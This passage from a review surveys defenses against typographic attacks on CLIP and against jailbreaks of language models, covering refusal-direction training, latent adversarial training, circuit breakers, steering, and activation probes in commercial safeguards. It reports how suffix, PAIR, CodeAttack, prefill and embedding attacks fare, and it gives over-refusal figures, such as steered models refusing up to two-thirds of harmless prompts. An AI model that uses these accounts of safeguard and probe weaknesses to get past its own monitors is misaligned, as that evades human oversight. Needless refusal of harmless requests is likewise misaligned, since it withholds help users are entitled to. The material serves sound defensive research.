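Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found better heads to switch off. They trained a sparse dictionary with separate features for each head, then compared the pictures that activate each feature. Pictures that activate a duck feature look alike, while those that activate a text feature, such as book covers, shop signs and bottles, have little in common except writing. Heads with many text features are likely to process text, and this method finds them without labeled pictures.

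They compared their method with *Dyslexify* and with Defense-Prefix, which instead learns an extra token to add to the text that CLIP matches with the image. The table gives average accuracy over the same five model sizes. The last three columns show results on sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Defense | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
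| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads off when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The large gain on Disentangling comes from fewer than 200 pictures, and PAINT has only 110. On RTA-100, which has 1,000, the improvement over *Dyslexify* is about four points. The method in the last row switches off a head only if its output is well above its normal level for pictures without text. This nearly eliminates the loss on ordinary pictures but provides somewhat less protection.

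As a control, which many interpretability experiments lack, Liu and colleagues also switched off 20 random, equally large sets of heads in each model. The average effect ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 8. In every model, switching off the chosen heads worked better than switching off the best random set. The margin was only 0.2 points in the largest model, but switching off random sets usually reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures far more.

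Their own comparisons also suggest that the sparse dictionary isn't essential. Ranking heads directly by how strongly text affects them, without any learned features, predicted the benefit of switching off each head about as well as the dictionary did. The dictionary's advantage is that it can find the heads without examples of added text. The useful diagnosis here identifies heads, and a full list of internal features may add little to it.

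The approach has had less success in chatbots that accept images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reported substantial gains there, but in the newer experiments a Gemma model gained about one point, and random heads worked equally well except on the hardest questions. A Qwen model also improved slightly, but an InternVL model didn't. This is probably partly because chatbots use the information at every image patch, so a word can still reach the language model even when it is no longer in the summary.

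None of these defenses has faced an adaptive attack. *Dyslexify* argues that such a test isn't feasible, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimize written text. But an attacker can try many fonts, sizes, positions and wordings without gradients and keep whatever works. Liu and colleagues suggest promising options for such an attack, including handwriting, heavily warped letters and very low contrast. Success against fixed sets of labeled pictures therefore meets only part of the standard.

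### Why written words are easier to fix than noise

Because a written word is a separate object in the picture, researchers can put it in a known place and look for attention heads that attend to it. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads hardly changed in the smallest model, with a rank correlation of 0.98. These heads seem to respond to writing in general, so switching them off works for words the researchers never tried. A PGD perturbation covers the whole picture, so researchers can't find the heads that respond to it by looking for attention to one region.

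CLIP can also lose its ability to read without becoming worse at recognizing cats. The word-reading scores show that the defense removes part of this ability, so users have to decide whether they need it. Non-robust features, by contrast, help the network recognize the objects themselves, so removing them may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

An attacker also has fewer options when the attack must look like writing, so a defense against written labels can concentrate on one route through the model. An attacker who can change all 3,072 values of a small picture can use any weakness the defender hasn't fixed. A defense against such noise therefore has to deal with nearly all the weaknesses at once, as adversarial training attempts to do.

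### Has anyone tried reducing overlap?

No published study seems to have tested reducing feature overlap as a defense in a full-size image model. Reducing overlap would mean storing fewer features or adding dimensions. The closest evidence comes from the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues built. Widening the last bottleneck in these models greatly reduced the overlap between classes but hardly improved accuracy under attack.

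An older defense on RobustBench similarly pushes the internal representations of different classes far apart. Its accuracy is 89.16% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.28% under AutoAttack. This counts against the idea that separating classes is enough for robustness, but it isn't a direct test of the superposition account, because two classes can be far apart overall while the features that distinguish them still overlap with hundreds of others.

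A direct test is difficult partly because the overlap between features is hard to measure. A training penalty based on a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might separate only the features in that dictionary and leave the others overlapping as much as before.

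## Has diagnosis produced better defenses for language models?

Some defenses of language models came directly from research on refusal directions and attention. Others act on activations but don't rely on an identified feature, so they are a useful comparison. The best evidence that a diagnosis helped comes from training a model to refuse even when researchers remove its refusal direction. The defenses that companies have put into products read activations without relying on an identified feature.

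No jailbreak works on a model that refuses everything, so a low attack success rate means little unless readers also know how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it scores on ordinary tests.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Adversarial training of language models takes a lot of compute because finding one successful attack can require thousands of runs of the model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposes skipping this search and subtracting the refusal direction during training instead, on the premise that jailbreaks work by suppressing that direction.

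They first checked the diagnosis on four kinds of successful jailbreak, including suffixes and hand-written prompts. When they reset the activation along the refusal direction to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak, all four kinds succeeded far less often. The model reaches this value naturally, which is necessary for a convincing reversal.

Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. It minimizes

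$$-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_r \mid H(x) - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_r \mid H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_a \mid H(x'))\big].$$

Here $H(x)$ is the model's activations for a harmful request $x$, $R$ is the refusal direction at each layer, and $y_r$ is a refusal. The last term covers harmless requests $x'$ and their helpful answers $y_a$. With probability $p$, the model has to produce the refusal without $R$, so it must learn to recognize harm by other signs. Training keeps changing the activations, so the researchers recompute $R$ every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Nothing is subtracted from the finished model's activations.

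The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for harmful changes to the vectors that represent the input words, and latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same for activations deeper in the model. The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Training | Suffixes | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
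|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| Refusal training, same data as ReFAT | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 65.0% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 65.2% |

Refusal training on the same data did nothing against suffixes or PAIR, so ReFAT's gain comes from the subtraction, not the extra examples. ReFAT made the model only slightly less useful, though the training data included 150 examples from the same collection as the harmless test requests. Without an attack, the ReFAT model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after refusal training.

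ReFAT's advantage over methods that don't target an identified feature is smaller. On Llama, ReFAT did better than CAT and LAT against PAIR but worse against suffixes. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, it beat CAT in seven of eight comparisons across the four kinds of jailbreak. It also needed about a tenth as many passes through the model as CAT or LAT. ReFAT had a large lead when the refusal direction was removed, but this result is less informative because ReFAT trains the model against exactly that intervention.

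Yu and colleagues also argue that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. They compared it with 99 random directions of the same length, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. This is an easy test to pass, because random directions barely overlap with the refusal direction. A gradient search like the one in LAT would be a harder test.

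Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama model, often by leading it to answer in another language or in slang. The researchers computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, so it may have covered only part of what the model needs to recognize.

### Searching for harmful changes to activations

The LAT model in that comparison came from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their method has the same two levels as adversarial training for images, but the attack changes activations instead of pixels:

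$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; L\big(g(f(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big).$$

The function $f$ is the part of the model up to the attacked layer, and $g$ is the rest. The inner search uses PGD to find the change $\delta^*$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely. The outer step then trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives the refusal $y$. In practice, the attack changes four layers spread through the model, and only at the prompt's tokens. The researchers specify the answer they want to prevent, but not the feature that leads to it.

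On Llama 3 8B, suffixes succeeded 19.7% of the time before any extra training, 3.9% after refusal training, and 0.9% when the researchers added LAT and a similar search over word vectors. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training, then fell to 3.3% with both additions. The final model scored 61.3% on MMLU, down from 63.8%, and still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. The researchers could still jailbreak the model with prompts they found by hand.

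An untargeted version, whose inner search only makes the correct answer less likely, did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. Knowing which outcome to prevent therefore seems to have helped, even without knowing which internal feature produces it.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) later studied how LAT affects the refusal direction, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They expected an untargeted version to spread refusal over more directions in Llama 2 7B, but it concentrated refusal in fewer. Two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, up from about 54% in the original model.

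They then removed each model's own refusal direction. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original model 20.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so LAT gave no extra protection against this intervention. A model trained against changes to its word vectors refused 38.1%. Here the diagnosis helped test a defense that researchers had built without it.

### Circuit breakers

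In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) focused on the model's answer instead of the user's request. They reasoned that jailbreaks differ greatly, but that a model has to represent harmful content to write it, whatever the prompt. "Circuit breakers" refers to the electrical safety device, not to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for.

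The method uses one set of harmful answers, $x_s$, and one set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals, $x_r$. The researchers leave out the requests that go with the harmful answers, because the model might otherwise be in a refusing state and not produce the activations they want to change. Training then minimizes

$$c_s\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h_{\text{new}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{old}}(x_s)\big)\Big) + c_r\,\big\|h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\|.$$

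At the start of training, the new activations $h_{\text{new}}$ equal the old ones, so the cosine similarity is 1. The first term falls as the activations on harmful text turn away from the original ones, and it reaches zero when they are at right angles. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its initial value while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same value. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, its activations diverge from the original model's and the text often turns into gibberish.

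Averaged over ten tests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on standard tests fell by less than 1%. Refusals on a set of real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

Circuit breakers also made a chat model that accepts images more robust to PGD. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, they cut the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 84%. This result doesn't show that they would protect image classifiers because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the method blocks harmful text, and a wrong label for an ordinary photograph isn't harmful.

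Circuit breakers depend on very little diagnosis. The researchers never identified a harmfulness feature, because the method changes whatever activations the model produces on harmful text. The new activations don't have to represent anything, either. Training also worked when the researchers pushed the activations toward a different random vector with positive entries at each step, though it failed with one fixed random vector.

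### What later tests found

The circuit-breaker paper reported that attacks on the vectors that represent the input words succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for such attacks, so this part of the original evidence for circuit breakers did not hold up. An ordinary chatbot user couldn't carry out these attacks, since they require access to the model's internals and the altered vectors need not match any real text.

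In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared circuit breakers and LAT with their own method, DeepRefusal. On Llama 3 8B, suffixes never worked against circuit breakers and worked 2% of the time against LAT. CodeAttack still succeeded 45.7% of the time against circuit breakers and 49.2% against LAT, compared with 87.1% on the undefended model. On Llama 2 7B, circuit breakers lowered the success rate of suffixes only from 34% to 24%.

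DeepRefusal cut CodeAttack's success rate to 0.2% on Llama 3. On Mistral, however, the rate was 73.5% with DeepRefusal and 15.4% with circuit breakers. None of these defenses was reliably the best, even against attacks that predated it.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. The same suffix method succeeded against the undefended Llama 3 8B 19.7% of the time in Sheshadri et al., 24.0% in Xie et al., 27.1% in Yu et al. and 44.5% in Zou et al. The papers used different requests and different programs to judge the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that errors by such judges can create the appearance of progress. In one of its comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends treating differences as only descriptive unless researchers report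 how much results vary across complete repeated runs. Comparisons within one paper, with the same requests and judge, are therefore the most useful.

Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defenses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that these include some defenses that work on activations. The low attack success rates from 2024 apply to the attacks of that time and to small models that are now old.

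### Changing activations while the model runs

Another approach strengthens refusal while the model is in use, without changing its weights. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this by amplifying an SAE feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then looked for features that were active while the model refused one harmful request. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They amplified candidates from this group on 250 test prompts and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

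They then held this feature at a strength of 10 or 12 and compared the results with those from using a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker works toward a harmful request over several messages. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
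|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Amplifying the feature made the model refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, but at the higher setting it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones and lost much of its general ability. The system prompt stopped more multi-turn attacks than either setting and had almost no effect on the two ability tests. But it made the model refuse 55.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 36.4% and 45.6% at the two feature settings.

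Refusals didn't cause the lower test scores. O'Brien and colleagues found none in the MMLU or GSM8K answers, and on MMLU the steered model chose answer C far too often. As a control, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which sometimes lowered scores even more. Most of the damage seems to come from holding any feature at an unnaturally high level. Steering Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

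O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious. *Centered Ablation* (2026) tested a version of this idea, amplifying a refusal direction instead of an SAE feature. The version that acted only on flagged prompts was among those that refused the fewest harmless requests. A modified refusal direction gave stronger protection than the usual one but caused more wrongful refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreak templates to 0.5%, while the usual direction got no lower than 3.3%. Its protection varied by template on Gemma 2 9B, where it held three templates to success rates between 0% and 16%, but a fourth still worked at least 54% of the time.

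Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defense on their finding that suffixes dominate attention just before the model answers. Of all the contributions that attention carries from the user's text to the fixed tokens before the answer, the defense selects the 1% with the highest attention weights and reduces them to a tenth of their size. It can do this without identifying which part of the prompt is the suffix.

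They tested it on 1,500 prompts with suffixes. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2 2B, to 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and to 23.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point, and scores on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell by at most 2.2. This is a much better tradeoff than amplifying an SAE feature, probably because the change is small and targets the route the attack uses.

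The same diagnosis suggests that weakening the strongest contributions may do little against hand-written jailbreaks, which dominate attention much less than optimized suffixes do. The researchers also created all the suffixes before applying the defense, so none was optimized against it. A useful control would be to weaken a random 1% of the contributions.

### Probes that flag harmful exchanges

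A probe reads the model's activations without changing them and flags harmful content. The system can then stop the answer. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little computation.

Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers, using the same training data for both and setting the probes to refuse about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. On Llama 3 8B, the average rate of harmful answers over five tests was 32.6% with no defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Detecting harmful text in the activations was therefore enough for most of the reduction. They caution that none of the attacks was designed to get past the probes.

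Probes have since become part of commercial safeguards. Anthropic protects its models with constitutional classifiers, which are separate language models that detect harmful exchanges. They are trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) added a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the protected model.

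The probe has to give a score at each token while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If an exchange starts harmlessly and turns harmful at the end, weighting every token equally would teach the probe to distrust the harmless beginning. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and weight the loss at that position by

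$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, a position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can then give the harmless beginning a low score with almost no penalty, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the decision on those combines both scores. The table compares this system with three that have no probe. An attack counts as a serious weakness if people whom Anthropic had invited to break the system used it to get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

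| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

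The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by a factor of about 8 compared with the two-stage system without a probe and by more than 40 compared with the single classifier. The final system refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier version in 2025. The two newer systems without probes had slightly lower refusal rates than the final system.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a single attack that worked on all eight questions. But at the rate seen in the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding only one in the final system could easily be chance.

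A test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks gives a better reason to think that activations help. The probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining it with that classifier worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the second ordinary classifier's were, which suggests that activations contain information that a classifier reading only the text misses. The probe did best when it read all the layers, so its advantage came from using more of the activations rather than from isolating a particular feature.

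Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain made fewer errors than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide.

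The main problem was long prompts. If a probe scores ten tokens in a 10,000-token document at 5 and the rest at zero, the average is only 0.005. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest scores instead of an average, and these did better on long inputs. Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini, but the researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

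### Does it help to know the feature?

Probes show that access to activations can be enough for a useful defense. To test whether identifying a feature improves a defense, researchers have to keep the training data the same and change only what they do to the activations, as Xie and colleagues did with DeepRefusal.

Like ReFAT, DeepRefusal removes a model's refusal direction while training it to refuse. It uses one fixed direction, chosen in advance for its effect on refusals. At each layer and token, it removes the direction with a probability set by $p$. The training data also include harmful answers that switch to a refusal partway through, to protect against the prefill jailbreak. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, where $p = 0$ means the same training with nothing removed.

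| $p$ | CodeAttack | Suffixes | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Removing the direction during training greatly weakened attacks that don't modify the activations directly. At $p = 0.5$, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 50% to 2%, and CodeAttack stopped working. On a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, refusals rose by 8.5 percentage points. The model's GSM8K score was three points lower than the original model's.

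Xie and colleagues also tried removing a separate direction at each layer instead of the single one they had selected. Suffixes then succeeded 68% of the time, more often than with no removal. This suggests that access to activations isn't enough and that removing the right direction matters, although the suffix tests covered only 100 requests on one model.

Recomputing the directions during training, as in ReFAT, also did worse, with suffix attacks succeeding 14% of the time. Xie and colleagues attribute this to unstable directions. But the prefill jailbreak succeeded 76.2% of the time in that run, compared with 0.4% for the separate-direction version. Something else may have gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence against ReFAT.

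These comparisons still leave out a direction unrelated to refusal. This control should be as active as the refusal direction, because removing a random direction would barely change the activations. It could, for example, be a direction that separates questions about science from questions about sport. If training without that direction also protected the model, much of the benefit would come from learning to cope with any strong disturbance.

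A defense can also work without the refusal direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned models using probes that detect harmfulness in the models' activations. Models trained with a continuously updated probe gave few harmful answers under suffix and prefill attacks, and removing their refusal directions afterward had little effect on their safety. The attacks were not adaptive, so the paper presents the method as a proof of concept.
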